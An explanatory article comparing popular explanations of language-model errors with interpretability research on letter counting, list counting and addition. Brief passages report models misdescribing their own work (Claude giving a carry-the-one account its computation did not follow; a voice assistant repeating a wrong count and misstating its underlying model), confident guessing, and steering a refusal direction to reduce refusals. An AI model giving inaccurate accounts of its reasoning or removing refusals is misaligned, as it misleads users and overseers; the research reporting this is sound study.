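# Folk Explanations of Language Model Errors and What Interpretability Finds

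## What counts as a folk explanation, and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, and it answers a question by producing one chunk of text at a time. It is often right, but it also makes mistakes that seem odd in a program that writes so fluently, such as miscounting letters, getting sums wrong, or citing articles that don't exist. Users, journalists, officials and many engineers explain these mistakes with short, intuitive accounts ("it's just autocomplete"). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, measure what happens inside the model when it makes a mistake, and their findings do not always agree with the intuitive accounts.

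One example is letter counting, which Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They gave small open models sentences such as "The number of p's in apple is" and recorded what each model wrote next. The models came from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, released in 2024, and had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The right answers were spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, so random guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. The basic Qwen and Gemma models mostly wrote "1", whatever the word.

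The popular explanation is that a language model never sees letters because it reads tokens, which are chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a group of digits. Datta and colleagues tested this by training a small classifier to read the letter count out of the model's internal activity at the last token of the word. On words that were new to the classifier, it was right more than 80% of the time in most layers, and it could read the right count even when the model went on to write the wrong number. In the last layers, probability moved away from the right count and towards the stock answer.

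This kind of error is an expression failure, meaning that a researcher can read the right answer from the model's internal activity but the model writes something else. The token explanation predicted instead that the count would never form. The finding does not completely refute that explanation, though. In the Qwen model that the team examined position by position, the classifier's accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce the number, so some of the information had been lost by then.

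### Folk explanations and who holds them

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes folk theories as intuitive, informal, and often half-stated models that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act towards it. A folk explanation is an intuitive, informal account of why a model behaved as it did. "Folk" describes the way a person explains something, whatever the person's education. Lin points out that the same researcher can hold both an informal account and a technical one.

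Folk explanations are easy to find among experts. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, discusses their well-known failure to count the r's in "strawberry". The word may reach the model as "str", "aw" and "berry", and insofar as the model lacks direct access to letters, the paper treats the failure as closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. This draws on a sound point from the linguist Noam Chomsky, that performing a task badly does not prove a lack of the underlying competence. But the explanation depends on how far the model lacks direct access to letters, which Datta and colleagues measured.

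Interpretability researchers start from folk explanations too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model, writes rhyming couplets. Since training rewards predicting one token at a time, they expected the model to improvise and pick a rhyme only at the end of the line. Instead, they found candidate rhyme words already active before the second line began. When they planted a different word at that point in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the planted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their tools missed the planning.

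Many folk explanations began as careful remarks with a limited scope. Lin recalls that "stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the size of language models, the origin of their data and the harms of synthetic text. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy about compression. People then used these phrases as general accounts of what a language model is. Each account is still partly true, which makes it hard to argue with because whoever holds it can always point to the true part.

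Lin sorts the confusions by four distinctions, each of which bears on how people explain errors:

- **Training objective and deployed system.** GeneGPT, a research system that connected the language model Codex to public genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Next-token prediction was going on in all of them.
- **Learned distribution and particular sample.** A model assigns probabilities to many continuations, and the user sees one of them. A single bad answer may be an unlucky draw.
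- **Three kinds of memory.** Training leaves information in the weights (the model's parameters). The current prompt and conversation hold more, and the product may keep files and user profiles outside the model altogether. "It forgot" means something different in each case.
- **Task competence and agency.** A model can be good at planning a holiday without wanting to go anywhere.

Lin uses these conceptual distinctions to diagnose six misconceptions and, through them, the wording of publishers' AI policies. The distinctions can show that an explanation confuses two things, but finding out what happened inside a model during a particular mistake requires measurement, and measurement needs a claim that could turn out false.

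### Seven explanations, put so that they can fail

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the common argument that a system cannot be a good model of a given mental capacity because its operations are merely statistics, linear algebra, or next-token prediction. The description may be accurate, but the conclusion does not follow, because almost anything can be described in less impressive terms, and claims about what is impossible in principle leave no room for evidence.

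Seven folk explanations cover the counting, arithmetic and factual errors that interpretability researchers have studied most closely. Each leads to a prediction once it is stated as a specific claim about the model's internals or the pattern of its mistakes.

| Folk explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot see letters | Internal activity holds no letter counts; errors follow the way a word splits into tokens | A classifier recovers the counts of unfamiliar words; errors persist when the letters arrive one by one |
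| It only predicts the next word | Errors lean towards whatever is common in text; nothing inside concerns later words or intermediate steps | Later words or intermediate results are active inside and change the output |
| It memorised its sums | Sums common in the training text come out right and rare ones wrong; each sum has its own stored answer | The same components serve many sums, including ones the model can hardly have met |
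| It looks facts up in a store | Each fact sits in one place; a wrong answer means a missing or mistaken entry, however the question is worded | The fact is present but comes out under some wordings and not others; many places contribute to it |
| Its data were wrong | The falsehood, or something close to it, stands in the training text | The text was right, or the right answer leads inside the model and then loses |
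| It does not know what it does not know | Internal activity looks the same for questions it can answer and questions it cannot | A signal inside separates the two, and altering the signal alters whether the model answers |
| It can tell us why it erred | The model's written account matches the steps that experiments find | The account describes steps that never took place |

These versions are stricter than many people who use the phrases would want. Someone who says "it's just autocomplete" may not mean to deny that a model can prepare a rhyme in advance. But if the phrase rules nothing out, it can't explain any particular error, because it would fit every other possible error equally well.

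Folk explanations can also be partly right, as the one about next-word prediction is. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report experiments by McCoy and colleagues on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. It deciphered simple coded messages 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. How common an answer is should not affect counting or deciphering, but it greatly affected GPT-4's accuracy. The next-word explanation therefore predicted that model's errors correctly, although its prediction about what happens inside a model failed in the couplets. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not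 Just Next Token Predictors*, says the view that these systems "just" predict the next token is popular among AI modellers, and objects on similar lines that it correctly describes how engineers build and train them but understates what they do.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. In one short example, Lindsey and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continues it with "Austin".

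The program first cuts the prompt into tokens and swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers that training has fixed for that token. The vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. There is one such stream for each token, and they run side by side through the layers of the model, with each layer adding something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a sum:

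$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ denotes the starting vectors, $h_\ell$ denotes the streams after layer $\ell$, and the two terms in the bracket are the contributions of layer $k$'s attention heads and MLP layer. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Because the contributions are added together, researchers can examine each component's separately.

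Attention heads move information between positions. The stream at the last token, "is", initially contains no information about Dallas. A head computes a query from the stream at "is", and a key and a value from the stream at each position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The weights sum to one, and the head adds the weighted mix of values to the stream at "is". A layer has many heads that work in parallel, each with its own matching rules.

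An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It expands the stream into a wider vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and shrinks the result back to the original size. According to Barez and colleagues, MLP layers do much of the transformation of features and the recall of facts. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that represents something a person can name. Researchers prefer features to single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In the model's activity on the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas, a word the prompt does not contain. A circuit is a set of features or components that interact to produce a behaviour.

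After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "is" by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It converts differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The surrounding software then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by probability, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

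An error can enter at any of these points. The heads may fail to bring the right information to the last position, or an MLP layer may turn it into the wrong thing. Late layers may lower a correct candidate's score. Or sampling may pick another token even though the correct one was the most probable, in which case the computation contains no fault.

### Tools that show what is present

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank evidence about a model on a three-level ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level is association, or whether A and B occur together. The next is intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The highest is the counterfactual, or whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence at one level does not support claims at a higher one. Their running example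 is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If some internal activity predicts refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not yet that the layer computes it. If altering the activity alters refusal, the researcher has a causal claim for the prompts tested, but has not shown that this is the only mechanism or that it will hold up against new ways of tricking the model. Why a model got a particular answer wrong is a counterfactual question, so answering it requires the kind of evidence that is hardest to get.

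A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity out of a model's internal activity. Datta and colleagues used about the simplest kind, which multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix to get one score per possible count and picks the highest. A very flexible probe may work out the answer itself, leading researchers to credit the model wrongly. The team sampled 1,000 words for each count of a letter, trained on 70% of the material and tested on words kept out of training, so a probe could not succeed by remembering particular words. A probe's main weakness is that it shows only an association, and later layers may never use what it finds.

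How easily a probe can read information from a model does not reliably show whether the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the tokens belonging to the objects, but swapping the activity at those tokens did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping the activity changed the answer, even though probes could recover little of the count.

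The logit lens is a readout that needs no training. A researcher takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the unembedding matrix to it, as if the model had already finished:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\, h_\ell$$

The result is a provisional ranking of next tokens at that depth. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model is given the sequence A B C A B, and the lens may show C entering the top twenty at layer 6 and ranking first at the final layer. Datta and colleagues used this method and found that the gap between the wrong count and the right one widened in the last layers. The lens can mislead because a middle layer may encode information in a format that the unembedding matrix is not suited to read.

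Newer readouts are designed to avoid the problem. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, published in 2026, measures how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, at the current position and later ones, and averages this effect over many prompts. It therefore picks up what the current activity makes the model more likely to write, both as the next token and later. Other tools have a language model describe the activity in plain sentences. These descriptions are easy to read, but Barez and colleagues warn that the describing model may be reconstructing the original prompt and guessing from it.

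### Tools that show what is used

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes. The crudest method is ablation, in which the researcher switches off a component by setting its output to zero or to its average, then runs the prompt again. If the behaviour collapses, it depended on that component. The model may still have been using the component even if the behaviour stays the same, because large networks often have several ways to produce the same result.

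Activation patching is more delicate and uses two runs. Datta and colleagues paired a clean sentence such as "The number of a's in apple is" with a corrupted one that asks about the p's instead. They saved the internal activity of the clean run, copied one piece of it into the corrupted run, and checked how far the output moved back towards the clean answer. Their yardstick is the logit of the clean answer minus the average logit of its rivals. Call its value $x$ in the clean run, $y$ in the corrupted run and $z$ after the patch. The score for each piece is the share of the lost preference that the patch wins back:

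$$\text{score} = \frac{z - y}{x - y}$$

If $x$ is 3, $y$ is −1 and $z$ is 1, the score is one half, meaning that this piece of activity alone restores half of the preference for the clean answer. A score of zero means that it contributes nothing, and a negative score means that it works against the answer. One attention head in the last layer of a Qwen model scored consistently below zero, which fits the logit lens results. However, the team kept only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the clean sentence, so that there was a preference to restore. The patching evidence therefore comes from cases that the model handled fairly well. Patching in general is also limited because it locates an influence without showing what information that influence carries.

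Steering adds a direction to a model's internal activity, or subtracts one, while the model runs. A common way to find the direction is to average the activity over prompts that the model refuses, then subtract the average over comparable prompts that it answers. Adding a multiple of that difference to the residual stream can make a model refuse more, and subtracting it can make it refuse less. Such an effect is good evidence that the direction matters, but poor evidence that it is all the model uses. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe detected a concept accurately but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

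Attribution graphs combine many such links to show how a model arrived at one output token. Lindsey and colleagues first trained a replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLP layers that used 30 million features instead of neurons. For a given prompt, they then computed how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "say Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active.

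A graph of this kind is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement. The team tested it by intervening on the original model, and fixed the graph's labels and groupings before measuring the effects. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain if the model had simply memorised a sentence about Dallas. The method's main weakness is that it gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

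### Three levels at which an error has a cause

Even a perfect account of a model's computation would only partly explain why it made an error. The neuroscientist David Marr held that any information-processing system can be studied by asking what problem it solves, by what procedure, and in what physical form. Ku and colleagues apply this scheme to language models. A slightly different division is more useful for explaining errors. It separates the pressure that training exerted on the model, the computation inside the model (Marr's procedure and physical form together), and the product built around the model, which has no counterpart in Marr's scheme.

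An explanation at the level of training pressure shows which errors to expect. For example, McCoy and colleagues derived the contrast between 29 and 30 from the training objective, without examining the model's internals. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the same kind of explanation for confabulation, in which a model presents a made-up answer as fact. It argues that models guess because training and the usual benchmarks, like many school exams, reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

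Even if they are right, a model that guesses may or may not have an internal signal that it is guessing. "It was trained to guess" is a claim about training, while "it does not know what it does not know" is about computation, so the first can be true while the second is false. Similarly, "it only predicts the next word" correctly describes the main training objective, but as a claim about the computation it conflicts with the Texas step in the Dallas prompt, which Lindsey and colleagues found and could replace with another.

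The product comprises everything between the model and the user: hidden instructions, search tools, filters, the rule for picking tokens, and the servers. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. At first this looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic investigated, and the incident notice on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September. Willison (2025) quotes the company's technical account, in which Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load and attributed the reported problems to "infrastructure bugs alone", of which there were three. Researchers using a probe or an attribution graph on a correctly working copy of the same model would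 have found nothing wrong.

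## Counting letters and items: is tokenization to blame?

"How many r's are in strawberry?" became the best-known trick question for chatbots in 2024, because GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, often answered "two". In Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024), the linguist Mark Liberman found that GPT-4o had begun to answer correctly, but a reader who asked "How many Rs are in strawberry?" still got "two". Another reader called tokenization "the root cause of this pathology". Many researchers agree. For example, *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) calls tokenization a key factor in such failures.

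### The case for tokenization

OpenAI's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned how many each token contains:

$$r(\text{str}) + r(\text{aw}) + r(\text{berry}) = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3$$

To count the three r's in "strawberry", a model has to rely on what it has learned about the word's spelling, because its input is tokens rather than the letters a person reads. GPT-4o's tokenizer makes the word a single token when it follows a space, as it does in most sentences. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives another split, into "st", "raw" and "berry".

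Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, argue that ordinary text is a poor way to learn spelling, because people hardly ever write down that "berry" contains two r's. They express this with mutual information, a measure of how much the surrounding text $X$ reveals about the spelling $C$ of a word:

$$I(X;C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}\right]$$

They put this quantity near zero for a model that reads tokens. That can't be literally right, because a word and its spelling determine each other, so any context that helps predict the word is equally informative about its spelling. The informal version of the argument, that text seldom spells words out in a form such a model can use, is sounder.

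Their experiment is more convincing than their formula. They trained small transformers from scratch on 19 artificial tasks, 7 about whole words (such as reversing their order) and 12 about letters (such as deleting every r). Most of the training used made-up words of four, six or eight random letters, each word a single token. Words with a letter missing or out of place were split into single characters, which gave the models indirect evidence about which letters each token contained. Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for much of the training and then rose suddenly.

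The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer. With 8,192 four-letter tokens, a model of 10 million parameters had not reached it after 750,000 training steps. A model of 45 million parameters took 180,000 steps, and one of 150 million took 81,000. When Cosma and colleagues added a small module that gave the model access to the letters in each token, the smallest model took 77,000 steps. The delay grew roughly with $\sqrt{|V| \cdot K}$, where $|V|$ is the number of tokens and $K$ the number of letters in each. This fits a theory in which a model learns separate links between tokens and letters until enough of them connect for a general rule to work.

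This is strong evidence that tokens slow the learning of spelling, because the team changed the model's access to letters and kept the training the same. But none of the 19 tasks involves counting, and even the largest model was tiny. The results also show that a big enough model can learn spelling through tokens, at least with artificial words. On Wikipedia sentences split by two real tokenizers, the smallest model without the extra module never learned spelling.

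In *StochasTok*, Sims and colleagues split the same text into tokens in several random ways during training, and the resulting models learned more about spelling.

### Giving the model the letters

If tokens hide the letters, a model should count correctly when it receives the letters one at a time. Xu and Ma (2025), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested this and two other popular conjectures. They drew 500 English words at random and asked nine models four kinds of questions about them. GPT-4o got 82% of the letter counts right, and the eight open models got between 27% and 61%.

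To test the tokenization conjecture, researchers overrode the tokenizer to split the word into single-letter tokens, leaving the rest of the question unchanged. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They also tried putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, but none of these changes helped all the models.

Another conjecture is that models have seen too little text written letter by letter. To test this, Xu and Ma gave them film reviews and tweets as strings of separate characters and asked which emotion or opinion each expressed. The models did only slightly worse than on normal text. This shows that they can assemble words from letters, although a model can judge a review from a few recognisable words, whereas counting letters requires it to account for every one. The last conjecture, from a theoretical paper, is that words with many different letters are harder. This was not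 the case for GPT-4o and Llama 3, but their accuracy did fall as words grew beyond about ten letters.

Letting the model work through the problem before answering helped most. Xu and Ma compared several prompts that asked for written reasoning with one that asked only for the number. Every reasoning prompt raised accuracy, and GPT-4o came close to 100%. Extra training helped less. Training Llama 3 on letter counts raised its accuracy on that task from 35% to 70%, but its accuracy at counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 58% to 35%.

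Xu and Ma conclude that the models already have the knowledge they need and that reasoning helps them use it. Spelling a word out probably helps because it puts each letter into the text as a separate token, so the model can keep a running tally for later steps to use. If it has to answer with just a number, it must recall the spelling and count the letters in one pass through its layers.

Models can miscount even when they write out the steps. In *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, an unmodified model used for comparison spells out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and then reports two r's. Language Log records that Liberman asked GPT-4o to count the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. The model listed a count for each word, but it skipped some words, miscounted others and gave a total of 56, although its own figures added up to 55. The right answer was 50, which it found on a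 second attempt and backed up with a short program. Tokenization may have contributed to the wrong counts for individual words, but it can't easily explain why the model added up its own list incorrectly.

Xu and Ma's claim to refute the tokenization conjecture goes too far. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, object that extra characters between the letters add noise and produce text unlike anything in the training data. A similar objection applies to forced single-letter tokens. A model trained on ordinary tokens may do badly on words split into pieces simply because it rarely sees them. The experiment shows that supplying the letters at question time is not enough, but it doesn't show how well a model would count if it had learned from letters from the start.

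Uzan and Pinter left the words intact and examined the models' errors. They asked seven models how many times a letter occurs in words of four to ten letters, and told them to answer with only the number. If splitting words into tokens causes miscounts, the number of tokens in a word should help predict them, but its average correlation with a correct answer was only −0.05. The correlation was −0.21 for word length and −0.31 for the true count, so letters that occurred more often were harder to count.

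Tokens mattered more when the models had to locate a letter in a word. The models found the first occurrence of a letter 44% of the time and the last occurrence 32% of the time, whereas they counted letters correctly 77% of the time. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, the strongest predictor of location errors was the length of the token containing the letter. Long tokens seem to obscure the order of their letters more than the number of letters. But all seven models were trained on tokens, so comparing words can't detect a difficulty that tokenization causes equally for every word.

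### Where the letter count gets lost

Datta and colleagues' probes could recover the right count from models that wrote the wrong one. The researchers tested these models on 10,000 prompts and also traced where the count becomes harder to recover. In Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, the probes recovered the number of times a letter occurs within a single token with more than 90% accuracy in the early layers. Accuracy was slightly lower at the last token of the word, where the model has to combine what its tokens contain, and much lower at the end of the prompt.

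So the model does receive information about letters, in that the vector for "str" comes to encode its r. Datta and colleagues looked for an attention head that specialised in moving this information to the end of the prompt and found none. Patching activity from a clean run into any one attention layer restored less than 5% of the preference for the right answer, and these effects were spread over many layers.

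The team then used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers per model to find where the wrong number became more likely than the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always writes "1", the attention heads of the last layer widened the gap by about 9 percentage points, the MLP layer just before them by 4, and the MLP layer after them by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, which spreads its answers almost evenly over 1, 2 and 3, nearly all of the effect came from the last MLP layer, which added about 7.5 points.

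Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the right answer, but their measure can't fully establish that. It is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{number written}) - P(\text{right number})$$

Suppose both numbers start at 30% and the wrong one rises to 60%. The gap grows by 30 points even though the right number stays at 30%. The patching results, in which one late attention head worked against the right answer, suggest that some real suppression happens in Qwen. But the late layers may still cause errors mainly by promoting a stock answer.

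Larger models did no better. The versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters and the versions trained to follow instructions had the same late-layer pattern. Most of those trained to follow instructions switched between "1" and "2" instead of repeating one number, and their accuracy was only around 40%.

### Miscounting words that are single tokens

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked models to count the word "apple" repeated ten times with spaces in between. Each "apple" is exactly one token, so tokenization does not obscure the items being counted. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14, and the smallest of three Qwen models always answered 8. The two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

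In Llama-3.2-1B, the wrong number comes from one MLP layer. When the residual stream enters layer 14 of 16, the logit lens shows "12" as the leading number. It is still "12" after the attention heads but becomes "8" after the MLP. The same change occurs for every list of 8 to 15 apples that Venkatesh checked, so the MLP is not estimating the length of the list.

When Venkatesh switched the MLP layer off, the model still miscounted. It still answered 8 for ten apples, and it answered 16 for twelve. For eight apples, where the stock answer had happened to be correct, it now answered 7. A gentler intervention worked better in Llama-3.2-3B. When Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP layer with its average over lists of different words, the model correctly counted nine and eleven apples, but answered 11 for ten. The late MLP layers clearly affect the wrong answer, but intervening on them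 doesn't always produce the correct one.

The layout of the list also matters. Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly once commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them. These separators did not help Llama-3.2-1B, but it correctly counted ten repetitions of the digit 1 or 0. These selective successes indicate that the models have some way of tracking repetitions.

Venkatesh's probes recovered the number of apples almost perfectly, even at the layers where the wrong answer took over. This is limited evidence that the model counted them, because each probe was trained on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples, and each additional apple made the prompt one token longer. A probe could therefore have worked out the number from the last token's position, even if the model had not counted anything.

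### Counting the items in a list

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on more material. They asked seven open models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, to count the items in bracketed lists. The 1,300 lists had between 3 and 15 items, which were common words, rare words, foreign words or random strings of letters and digits. The random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as the common words. All seven models still counted the random strings better than the common words, although the random strings should have produced the most errors if heavy splitting made counting harder.

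The table gives the percentage of correct answers for both kinds of list. The last two columns cover only lists of common words that the model got wrong. They show how often one probe recovered the true count and another recovered the number the model wrote.

| Model | Right, common words | Right, random strings | True count recovered from errors | Written number recovered from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
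| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 58 | 77 | 89 | 55 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 70 | 92 | 85 | 45 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 86 | 93 | 86 | 44 |
| R1-Distill Qwen, 32B | 45 | 70 | 93 | 40 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 38 | 46 | 90 | 67 |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 30 | 45 | 95 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 43 | 54 | 96 | 76 |

The random strings also differ from one another more than common words do, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The result rules out the simple claim that more tokens mean more errors, but the input could still affect errors in subtler ways.

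The models also made different errors on the same prompts. Qwen 32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of the lists of eleven, because it tends to replace an odd number with a neighbouring even one. Gemma 27B had a similar tendency. OLMo's errors clustered on a few mid-range numbers, and Llama's were nearly always too low. A shared obstacle in the input would probably make the models fail in roughly the same way.

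The probes recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of wrong answers, but Ait Hou and colleagues caution that many such cases are not in themselves a sign that the model suppresses the correct count. OLMo's probe was right on 96% of the lists, and OLMo itself was wrong on 70%. If these results were independent, the probe would be right and the model wrong on $0.96 \times 0.70$, or about 67%, of the lists. The actual figure was 66.5%.

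To get better evidence, the team looked only at the wrong answers and tested cruder methods on them. A probe trained on shuffled counts was right about 7% of the time. Always naming the most frequent true count among the errors would be right 11 to 26% of the time. The most demanding comparison is with a probe trained to read the number the model actually wrote, which was right 40 to 76% of the time. At the moment of answering, then, the true count is easier to read from the model's internal activity than the number it is about to write, by a large margin for Qwen and a much smaller one for OLMo and Llama. Longer lists also make longer prompts here, so these probes may also be reading position.

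Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to repair the errors by reversing and halving the output of one late MLP layer. This corrected 20 to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models but only about 6% in Gemma, which made the same kind of mistake. In Qwen, it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. A far simpler remedy, having the model list the items one by one before giving the number, raised accuracy to between 97 and 100% in Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo.

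### What tokenization explains

Counting items is a different task from counting letters. Spaces separate the items in a list, and even an item that takes several tokens is fully present in the input. The letters of "berry" are not in the input, so the model has to supply them from memory. Evidence that tokenization doesn't cause errors in counting list items therefore doesn't rule it out as a cause of errors in counting letters. Ait Hou and colleagues limit their conclusion to lists.

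Tokenization explains well why models learn spelling slowly, and probably why they have trouble locating a letter within a word. It does not explain well the particular numbers they write, such as Qwen's "1", which is an expression failure. Expression failures also occur when models count list items, where no letters are hidden, so a model can miscount for reasons unrelated to spelling.

The two causes may also work together. If a model has learned spelling only weakly and indirectly, the count that reaches the end of the prompt may be too weak to override its bias toward a particular number. To test this, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on letters and one on tokens, and compare their late layers. Tokenizers also group digits, so a similar question arises about arithmetic.

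### Newer models

Researchers need a model's weights to probe or patch it, so the internal studies used open models, most of them released in 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These models are small and old compared with the leading commercial systems of 2026, and the same late layers may not cause counting errors in those systems.

Evidence about newer commercial models comes mostly from single conversations, which can show that errors occur but not how often. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made errors on slight variations, including a misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. If so, a correct answer about "strawberry"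 is weak evidence of how well a model counts letters in general.

Reasoning makes such errors much rarer, judging by GPT-4o's near-perfect scores and by the three open models that listed items before answering. A leading model that reasons first, or writes a line of code, should have little trouble with letters. That is an inference from older models, though, and models still occasionally miss easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model answered 92.4% of the questions correctly every time on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of questions that people find easy in general, rather than letter counting specifically.

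Commercial products can still miscount letters when they answer without reasoning. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video from September 2026 in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen", which has four. It spelled the word out correctly, then repeated that there were three. The voice mode said it ran on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee explained that it used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so.

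## How language models add two numbers

Two popular explanations of how a language model adds contradict each other. One is that the model memorised the sums from its training text, and the other is that it adds column by column from the right and carries the one, as pupils do.

A model could score well on small sums either by memorising the answers or by calculating them. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so a model with billions of parameters could store every answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three open models on all of them. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Scores on longer numbers are more informative. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested GPT-3.5 on 90 random sums with numbers of seven to nine digits, and it got 97.8% right when the numbers were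 written with commas. There are about 81 trillion pairs of seven-digit numbers alone, so the model can't have memorised those sums whole. It could still have memorised the sums of short groups of digits and strung them together, which is why researchers examine how models add even small numbers.

### 36 + 59, step by step

Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "calc: 36+59=". To find what each feature responded to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 prompts of this form and plotted it on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature that tracks the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that tracks final digits appears as evenly spaced dots.

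The graph contains two paths that run in parallel:

- **Size.** A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit.** A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5".

The estimate of 92 and the last digit of 5 together give 95. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to the estimate. It is 3 away, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so the estimate can be off by up to 4 and still lead to the right answer.

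A pupil would add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. In the graph, no feature adds the 3 and the 5, and no 1 passes from the ones to the tens. The model doesn't need a carry because it estimates the sum from both whole numbers. A simplified graph can omit weaker steps, so it doesn't prove that no carrying took place. Claude described the school method when asked how it had got 95, but the graph shows a different route to the answer.

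The last-digit path relies on memory. Lindsey and colleagues call its central features a lookup table and point out that many people also know the one-digit sums by heart. But the table is small, because it needs only one entry for each pair of final digits. The entry for 6 and 9, in either order, covers 200 of the 10,000 sums. A model that had memorised whole sums would need a separate entry for each of those 200.

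### The same feature in journal dates

Lindsey and colleagues found the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature active in texts that contain no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical measurements that each lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and the model was about to predict that it ended at minute 45.

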